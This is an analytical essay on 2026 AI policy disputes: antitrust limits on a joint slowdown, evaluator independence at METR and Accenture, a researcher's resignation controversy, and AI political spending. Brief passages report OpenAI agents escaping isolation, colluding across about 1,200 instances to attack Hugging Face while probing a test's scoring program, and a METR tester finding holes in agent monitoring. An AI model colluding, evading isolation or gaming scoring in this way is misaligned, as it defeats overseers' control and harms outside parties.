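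Some AI company employees also want coordination. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July 2026 employees' letter, compared runaway AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction and said that companies must coordinate to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools for slowing AI development across the whole frontier, Fortune (2026) reported.

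But the table would also fit two companies fixing prices. Both would profit from keeping prices high, but each would be tempted to undercut the other. The companies' incentives are the same in both cases, so their eagerness to cooperate doesn't show whether the public would benefit. High prices hurt customers. A slowdown could also hurt them by delaying useful products, but it could protect people who never bought anything from either company.

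David Sacks thinks that if the companies find their unreleased models frightening, they can slow down without each other's cooperation. In his September post, which also argued for product liability, he told Amodei and Altman, "You guys are the frontier", and said that they had a duopoly there. Townhall quotes his demand that they "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

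Sacks's argument is strongest when the leaders are far ahead. A company can wait three months and still be in front if it has a year's lead, but not if its lead is two months. Anthropic's six-week training delay needed nobody's permission, which supports Sacks, but Google was releasing new models at the time. In the same post, Sacks suggested that the two companies simply agree not to build superintelligence. If he meant a deal between them, it would be risky under antitrust law.

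### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some kinds of agreement automatically, without hearing any justification, and agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. A court could see a joint pause as a promise by competitors to stop developing and selling products.

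Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety as one of them. An engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price argued before the Supreme Court in 1978 that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks catastrophic AI risks might persuade a court to be more lenient, since they would fall mainly on people outside any transaction, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

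The closest precedents involve carmakers. In 1969 American manufacturers settled a Justice Department lawsuit accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would look similar, except that the carmakers were accused of holding back technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI may endanger it.

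The legal risk also depends on how companies arrange a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other companies stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. There is hardly any legal risk if each company decides for itself, but the risk is high if they sign a contract with each other. A middle version, in which each company separately hires the same auditor, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

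| What the companies do | Legal risk in the US | What government would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each decides alone to slow down | Low, because there is no agreement | Nothing |
| They share information about security threats | Low, if they don't discuss prices or release plans | Little; guidance on cybersecurity already exists |
| They lobby together for a safety law | Low, because courts protect joint lobbying | Decide whether to pass it |
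| Each hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain | Issue guidance on such schemes |
| They sign an agreement to pause | High | Grant an exemption, preferably by statute |
| They obey a law that orders all of them to pause | Very low | Pass the law |

To work, a joint pause would need firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these would also increase the companies' legal risk because they would help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

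The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Amodei asking the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need one to talk about safety, and several experts pointed to an official statement that companies may share information about cybersecurity. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests. Sacks therefore has a point about talking, but Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reports that some American competition specialists fear a collective slowdown would be an illegal agreement.

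Andrew Ferguson was the first federal official to comment. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce antitrust law. A few days after Amodei's essay, he said that companies asking for both regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. A month earlier he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), so he presumably thinks there is competition to lose.

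The companies wanted more than a narrow waiver for conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration later dismissed the request as an attempt to dig a moat.

An agency's promise not to sue would only partly protect the companies, because state attorneys general could still bring cases, and so could private parties, who can claim three times their losses. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring. This is awkward for accelerationists, because even a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would have to either arrange it with the other companies, which may be a cartel, or ask Congress to order it, which Sacks calls regulatory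 capture.

That doesn't mean the companies should write the terms. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". He runs a smaller competitor, so he has an interest in objecting, but an exemption might also hurt people in his position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that keep it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion. Congress could, for instance, limit an exemption to named safety topics, require officials to attend the meetings and let it expire after a year.

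Any agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express points out that Amodei took the American-Soviet arms talks as a model for limiting AI's self-improvement, but the two sides in those talks could count missiles by satellite. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, which is why Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any slowdown. They would need the trust of every company involved, including those that suspect them of favouring Anthropic.

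### METR's ties to Anthropic

Critics attack METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) more than any other evaluator. It began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, and became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. Christiano, a former housemate of Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, was one of Anthropic's first trustees. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes further and claims that Amodei and his associates created the whole AI safety industry.

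The American Conservative alleges that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, and stresses Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy did make grants to the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR was still a team at the center. But Karnofsky stopped running Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic. The stronger link between the two is Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder and an early investor in Anthropic. METR also received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many philanthropists.

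METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic said in September that METR would use its own funding for any embedded work. This answers the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks, because METR's policy might not cover investors or foundations that hold shares in AI companies. METR could settle this by publishing a list of its large donors and their stakes in those companies.

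Access may influence an evaluator more than money does. METR's reputation depends on seeing what other researchers can't, and each company decides whether to give it access. METR has also accepted free use of models and computing credits from companies. An evaluator that expects to need a company's permission again next year has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the evaluator's salaries come from elsewhere.

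Under the October agreement, Anthropic has given the six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. The researchers don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require it to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

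The terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the agreement became public, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish without long delays and disclose any limits on their access.

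### What METR has found

METR's reviews of Anthropic have become more intrusive over time. For a review in 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. But METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, and METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

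METR has also examined Anthropic's competitors by the same process. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR's most damaging report concerned OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. The report shows that METR will publish findings that embarrass a powerful company, but it can't show that METR is independent of Anthropic, because an evaluator that favoured Anthropic would also have been happy to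 criticise Anthropic's main rival.

METR's November report on Anthropic is a better test. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which suggests that they didn't assume the result from the start.

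That finding is not clearly bad for Anthropic, since Amodei had based his call for a slowdown on the same acceleration. It was less welcome when METR researcher Ajeya Cotra later wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Cotra used to work at Open Philanthropy, and Sacks would expect someone with that background to protect the company.

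Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR told readers that some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk were missing, almost the opposite of what it had been able to say in the spring. The right to complain about a redaction is useful because readers learn that something is missing, but they still can't judge the evidence themselves.

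METR's record therefore counts against the claim that it is a front for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that six people are enough. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who thinks the six will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models improve.

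### The Accenture contract

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion of its own in building evaluation capacity over five years. The American Conservative says instead that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over that period, but the announcement gives no price for Accenture's services. It is therefore a mistake to divide the $1 billion by five to get a yearly cost of evaluation and then ask whether smaller companies could afford it.

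The critics are right about the conflict of interest, however. Anthropic says it will pay Accenture directly for now because the work is urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses use AI. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude. An evaluation that found Claude unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

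On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for evaluators. One condition, quoted in The Straits Times, was that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier companies. Accenture appears not to meet it. The researchers also opposed any payment that depends on the findings, but their conditions did not rule out payment itself.

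Anthropic's own standards are demanding too. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists them as expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. A paid consultant whose business is built partly on Claude isn't very independent. SecureBio isn't free to publish, because it needs Anthropic's approval first. Of the three evaluators, METR comes closest to meeting all four standards.

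### Auditors, rating agencies and bank examiners

In finance, companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings and can choose between agencies. Before the financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to huge numbers of mortgage-backed securities. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006. Bad forecasts explain part of this, but an agency that was too strict also risked losing business to a competitor.

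Auditors have faced the same pressure from consulting work. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, a rule that would disqualify Accenture if applied to AI. It also made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, required the lead partner to change every five years and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

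There is also experimental evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories and assigned them auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that other inspectors might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to measure again than an AI model's hidden tendencies. But the experiment is strong evidence that honest auditing depends on how the market for auditors works as well as on the auditors' character.

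Anthropic prefers to compare its evaluators with bank examiners, some of whom work permanently inside the largest banks. National banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, which suggests that payment by the assessed company doesn't rule out effective oversight if the company can't choose or dismiss the assessor. The comparison fails on enforcement. The political scientist David Karpf points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators are effective because serious government penalties back them up. METR can publish a criticism, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a release.

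Examiners who work inside a bank can also begin to think like its staff. After the financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described supervisors who deferred too readily to the banks they oversaw. METR's researchers are at greater risk because they come from the same small field as the people they assess, and Anthropic could one day offer them jobs.

### Safeguards that would answer the objection

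| Question | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | A stronger arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | A public body, or a lottery among qualified organisations |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | Anthropic | A central fund that every frontier company must pay into |
| Who decides what to publish? | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Not disclosed | The evaluator, with an outside referee for disputed redactions |
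| How often do evaluators rotate? | No term announced | No term announced | Staff change every few years and can't join the company soon afterwards |

Appointment is the most important of these, and Anthropic has given up the least control over it. If the companies paid evaluators through a shared fund, no evaluator would depend on a single company for money. But an evaluator would still have a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic if Anthropic could drop it. Having a public body assign evaluators would also address Sacks's complaint that Anthropic wants its own friends to police its competitors. If Google suspected an evaluator of bias, it could ask for a different one, and the public body would decide whether the objection was reasonable.

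This might not satisfy someone who distrusts the government as much as the companies. Officials could favour politically friendly evaluators, or use them to punish a company they disliked. Choosing evaluators by lottery would reduce that danger, but a lottery and rotation both need a pool of several qualified organisations, which doesn't exist yet. Until there are more evaluators, it would be easier to rotate individual researchers than whole organisations.

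Disputed redactions need a referee because both sides can have a good case. Publishing METR's missing analysis of bottlenecks could well have both helped competitors and shown that the danger was growing. A security-cleared official could read the full text and decide how much the public should see. Governments could also receive the complete report when the public can't, and act on a finding that Anthropic has good reason to keep from its rivals.

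## Which side has more money, staff and office in politics?

Since 2025 accelerationists have had more election money than safety advocates and have held more senior posts in the US government. In 2023 safety advocates had the advantage in Washington, where one grant-maker paid for many AI experts in congressional offices and think tanks. Neither side has gained reliable control of policy. Congress has passed neither the override of state AI laws that accelerationists wanted nor the binding national rules that safety advocates want.

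### Where to count Anthropic

Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in the rules, but it also funds election campaigns that favour stricter ones. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a political network led by two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. That money can fairly be counted as a rich corporate backer's support for the safety advocates, or as AI industry spending, in which case the industry funded both sides of the 2026 campaign. Any comparison should therefore list Anthropic separately.

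OpenAI is nearly as hard to place on one side. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have been among the main donors to the accelerationists' largest super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. But the company asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026.

Some donors' money has little to do with AI policy. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to support Republicans in Texas. Musk runs an AI company but agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow down, so it makes little sense to count his donations for either side. Dustin Moskovitz has also given large sums to Democrats for reasons that go well beyond AI.

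### The network Politico described in 2023

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows.

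Three senators led Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two congressional committees.

Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks were much larger. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. RAND received $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend the money as he saw fit. That September, Matheny became one of Anthropic's first trustees.

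The clearest example of experts pushing a particular policy is an email that RAND's Jeff Alstott sent in April 2023. He sent a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the proposal wasn't final. It also said that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

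Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks and did not send fellows to particular offices. His reply is slightly at odds with an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it expected no particular worldview. Senators' offices said that the fellows worked under senior staff and that senators made their own decisions.

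Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said it was "misguided" to think that his organisation, its funders or its grantees were after money. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing start-ups. Several academics disagreed, including the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji, who thought licensing would entrench the leading companies. This is the regulatory capture claim, but Raji made it out of concern about bias and misinformation rather than a wish to speed up AI.

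Politico's investigation is strong evidence that a network of safety advocates had access to the people writing AI bills, but weaker evidence that they got their way, since Congress never passed a licensing law. Jack Clark of Anthropic had tweeted that June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", so the AI company closest to the network publicly opposed its main proposal. Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown because Congress had so few technical staff, though the companies' lobbyists could have filled the same gap.

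### Advocacy grants since then

The grants to CSET, RAND, Horizon and the Center for AI Safety that Politico itemised add up to about $121 million between 2019 and 2023. That total leaves out other grants and includes work on biosecurity and on national security questions unrelated to extinction. Leading the Future, the accelerationists' super PAC, raised slightly more than that total in 2025 alone.

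David Sacks gave a much larger figure in November 2025, when he blamed public hostility to AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Fortune's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Such totals usually combine many years of grants and mix technical research with campaigning. Open Philanthropy's largest recent offer of AI money, for example, was about $40 million in early 2025 for technical safety research. A study of how models deceive people may eventually influence politics, but it isn't comparable to a television advertisement against a candidate.

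The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, supports campaigning more directly. According to *Follow the Power*, a commentary by Amuse on X that is hostile to safety advocates, the fund recommended over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, about $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and roughly $500,000 for Encode AI in 2025. That is a little over $4 million for three groups that ask for stronger rules. In September 2026 these grants became part of an accusation about an Anthropic researcher.

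### Was Jacob Coxon's resignation a coordinated campaign?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Amuse on X, his thread got more than 123 million views within 24 hours, and a senator cited it within 15 hours.

Sacks said on the All-In podcast that the announcement was orchestrated, and his evidence was mostly the timing. According to Amuse on X, The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive at 7:46 pm Eastern time and Coxon's thread went up at 8:04 pm. Three safety advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Coxon's account had almost no followers or earlier posts. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026),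 a French translation of the podcast argument, adds that Tallinn funds all three groups and was a lead investor in Anthropic's first large funding round.

Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) found two connections to Moskovitz. Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz gives. The 14th person to share the thread worked at Coefficient Giving.

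The Journal reported the resignation before the announcement, so somebody must have told it. But newspapers often agree to hold a story until a set time, and anyone who wants attention for leaving a job might offer a newspaper an exclusive. The speed of the first shares is better evidence that Coxon had told other people, since few strangers would have been watching an empty account on a Tuesday evening.

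Coxon partly confirms this. The Journal's later profile of him, carried by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. They quickly spread his message. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), Coxon told The Washington Post that he had gathered about 10 people in a group chat to amplify the post, but had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement beforehand.

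Coxon's answer on television is harder to defend. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on his "whistleblowing and coming out", and he replied, "Not at all." Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, later obtained an email sent that day in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book him for an interview. Two people told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him. DEY. also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that Pirate Wires' report doesn't show he invented his warnings.

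If the email is genuine, Coxon's answer to Baier was misleading. The email doesn't contradict what he told the Post, because it dates from the day after his thread. More seriously, RedState says DEY. had already booked interviews for Nate Soares, who heads Yudkowsky's institute, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. That would mean the firm knew about the announcement beforehand, but RedState doesn't say when the interviews were booked.

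The evidence about funders is weaker. Calvin's employer receives money from Tallinn's fund, but a campaigner who wants AI regulation would share a viral warning about AI whoever paid his salary. The link to Wildeford is also incomplete. He works for the AI Policy Network, but the grant that Amuse on X lists went to the AI Policy Institute, and Amuse on X doesn't explain how the two are connected. It also concedes that "no document shows Tallinn directing a post".

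Tallinn's financial interest doesn't clearly support Sacks's claim either. Coxon accused Anthropic of endangering everyone about ten weeks before the company sold shares to the public, when Tallinn's stake was worth billions. A scare that led to rules favouring Anthropic could have helped Tallinn eventually, but it immediately risked lowering the value of his shares.

Sacks also suggested that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long promoted AGI, makes a similar argument in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), though he thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt. Coxon did work at Anthropic only briefly, for about four months according to RedState, or under two according to someone quoted in Townhall. Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later joined London's rationalist community,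 which overlaps with EA.

But Coxon had worked at OpenAI since 2023, on the first stage of training new models. A former colleague there remembered him as a "normal researcher", and a friend who thought the work was dangerous failed to talk him out of it. An activist planning a public exit would hardly need to spend three years making the models more capable. Coxon also told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised.

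Ten friends and three advocates can explain how Coxon's warning spread in the first half-hour, but not how it reached 100 million views. Fortune (2026) counts at least four earlier safety-motivated departures or mass statements from AI companies since 2023, and none had a comparable effect. One difference it identifies is that Evan Hubinger, who still leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so the warning reached people who had recently seen an AI accident in the news.

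Coxon and some safety advocates coordinated the publicity, at least informally. Showing a campaign of the kind Sacks alleges would require messages from before 8 September in which an organisation recruited Coxon, wrote his thread or paid for its promotion. A contract between him and DEY. dated before then would be good evidence. Proving that Tallinn was involved would require an instruction from him or his fund, or a grant that paid for this work. The newsletter Obsolete calls such claims "conspiracy theories", which is reasonable about the funders but too dismissive of the evidence about the publicity.

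### The Stanford Review's larger theory

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, treats Coxon's resignation as one step in a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to get a government-mandated slowdown. The other steps, in its account, are the Hugging Face attack, the employees' open letter of July 2026 and Amodei's September essay.

| Claim | How it compares with other evidence |
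| --- | --- |
| Over 1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to escape their test environment | Overstated. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. |
| Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who had both taken donations from Anthropic, introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack | Weak evidence of a plan. Obernolte's was an amended version of an earlier bill, and its enforcement was stronger than in Anthropic's own draft. Companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so any such money came from employees or a political committee. |
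| Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise the employees' letter | Supported, but the help was not secret. |
| Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, come from EA | Partly supported. Hedley has worked for an EA grant-maker. Adler's link is an institute that promotes technological progress, and he has publicly criticised Anthropic. |
| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both of the Encode funders that the newspaper names | Wrong about the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded with four other people and doesn't run. |
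| The METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the attack have EA backgrounds | Largely supported, but OpenAI published its own report on the same day and accepted that its agents were responsible. |
| The press and safety advocates knew about Coxon's thread in advance | Supported for the Journal and probable for some advocates. |
| Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay within hours | Overstated. All three supported slowing down, but Altman and Musk did not endorse the whole plan. |

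The newspaper also includes details that prove nothing. It reports that Hedley's former employer received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund, but Hedley joined in 2024, more than a year after the fund collapsed. It also describes the past relationships of Redwood's founder, which don't affect whether Redwood's report was accurate.

Its main problem is the word "premeditated". OpenAI's agents set off the sequence of events, and nobody has suggested that effective altruists made them do it. Campaigners who had wanted a slowdown for years used the attack to argue for one, much as opponents of nuclear power use a reactor accident. Such campaigning takes preparation and money, and the Review has identified organisations that supplied both. It has not shown that they controlled the executives, the members of Congress and the 1,000 or more employees who also acted that summer.

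The other side has faced a similar accusation. Calvin received a press inquiry from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called Acutus but could find no record of such a journalist. Model Republic, which investigates AI companies, found that the site's database was open to the public and recorded how AI had reviewed its articles. Tom's Hardware traces connections from Acutus to the super PAC Leading the Future. X users had shared Acutus's articles only four times, and about half of that activity came from the head of a public relations firm. One of the firm's clients is a consultancy whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Links through a shared client or donor don't prove that Leading the Future ran Acutus or that Tallinn ran Coxon's announcement.

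### What Andreessen says Biden's officials told him

Marc Andreessen traces his move into politics to meetings with Biden administration officials in the spring of 2024. He told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that the officials had advised him not to fund AI start-ups. By his account, they said the government would permit only two or three large AI companies, which it would protect from competition and control closely. When he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024.

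If officials did say this, it would be the strongest evidence for the capture claim, because it would mean the government was planning a protected market. But Andreessen didn't name the officials and has published no notes of the meetings. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, disputed the description when the journalist Ezra Klein asked about it in March 2025.

The Biden administration's public actions also count against the claim that it wanted to shelter two or three AI companies. Biden's executive order of October 2023 told agencies to promote competition in AI. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the partnerships OpenAI and Anthropic had with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being.

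Both sides could be describing the same conversation. An official might have predicted that only a few companies could afford the largest models and that those companies would work closely with the government, and a start-up investor could easily have heard that as a threat. Notes made at the time would help settle what was said.

### Who has held office

Safety advocates had their best access to the federal government under Biden. Matheny advised the White House on technology and national security before he ran RAND. In April 2024 Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department. Both jobs were important, but neither man could set policy for the whole government.

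Accelerationists and their allies gained more senior positions after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Sacks became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a senior White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, one of the firm's managing partners, became head of the agency that manages the federal workforce. The Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the testing institute's name. Sacks gave up the title of AI czar in 2026 but became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Trump also appointed Andreessen, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg to the council.

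Nobody with comparable ties to EA has held a senior White House job under Trump. In 2026 the administration ordered limits on access to Anthropic's new models, its second major dispute with the company within six months. If EA secretly ran Washington, it would presumably have prevented that order.

### Lobbying

Companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. In 2024 OpenAI reported about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $700,000. In 2025 each spent roughly $3 million, while Meta spent about $26 million. Meta's total covers everything from children's safety to tax, so most of it is unrelated to this dispute. But it shows roughly how much lobbying capacity an established technology company has when AI legislation comes up.

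Staff numbers show a similar pattern. The consumer group Public Citizen found more than 3,400 lobbyists working on AI-related issues in 2023, about 85% of them for companies or their trade groups. Politico counted about a dozen Horizon fellows that year. The comparison makes the accelerationists' opponents look more outnumbered than they were, because the lobbyist count includes people who spent very little time on AI, such as some who lobby for hospital chains. A fellow inside a senator's office may also have more influence than several lobbyists outside it.

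### The super PACs

Effective altruists were the first to spend heavily on elections. In 2022 a super PAC that Bankman-Fried funded spent more than $10 million backing Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy, in a Democratic primary in Oregon. The group campaigned on preventing pandemics, not on AI, and Flynn lost badly.

Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman backed the launch of the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025. It supports candidates who want a single national framework for AI rather than a patchwork of state rules. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025 and had over $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026.

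| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | More than $125 million | Raised in 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $116 million | All their political donations for the 2026 elections, including those to Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million | The same |
| Anthropic | $20 million | Its February 2026 donation to Public First |

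The first three rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Leading the Future's first-year income was about six times Anthropic's donation. The gap between the two sides was narrower than that, because Public First has other donors and Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports regulation, joined in June 2026. The New York Times reported that Meta, which is on the same side as Leading the Future, planned to spend a further $65 million, mostly on state elections.

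Leading the Future did well in the early primaries. It spent more than $1 million to help the Democrat Melissa Bean win in Illinois, and $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas, who all won or reached a run-off. It also promised to spend millions against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, and he lost his congressional primary. His defeat may have mattered more than any victory if other legislators concluded that writing an AI bill could end their careers. Public First also had successes. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee beat a progressive challenger after one of Public First's committees spent over $1.6 million supporting her.

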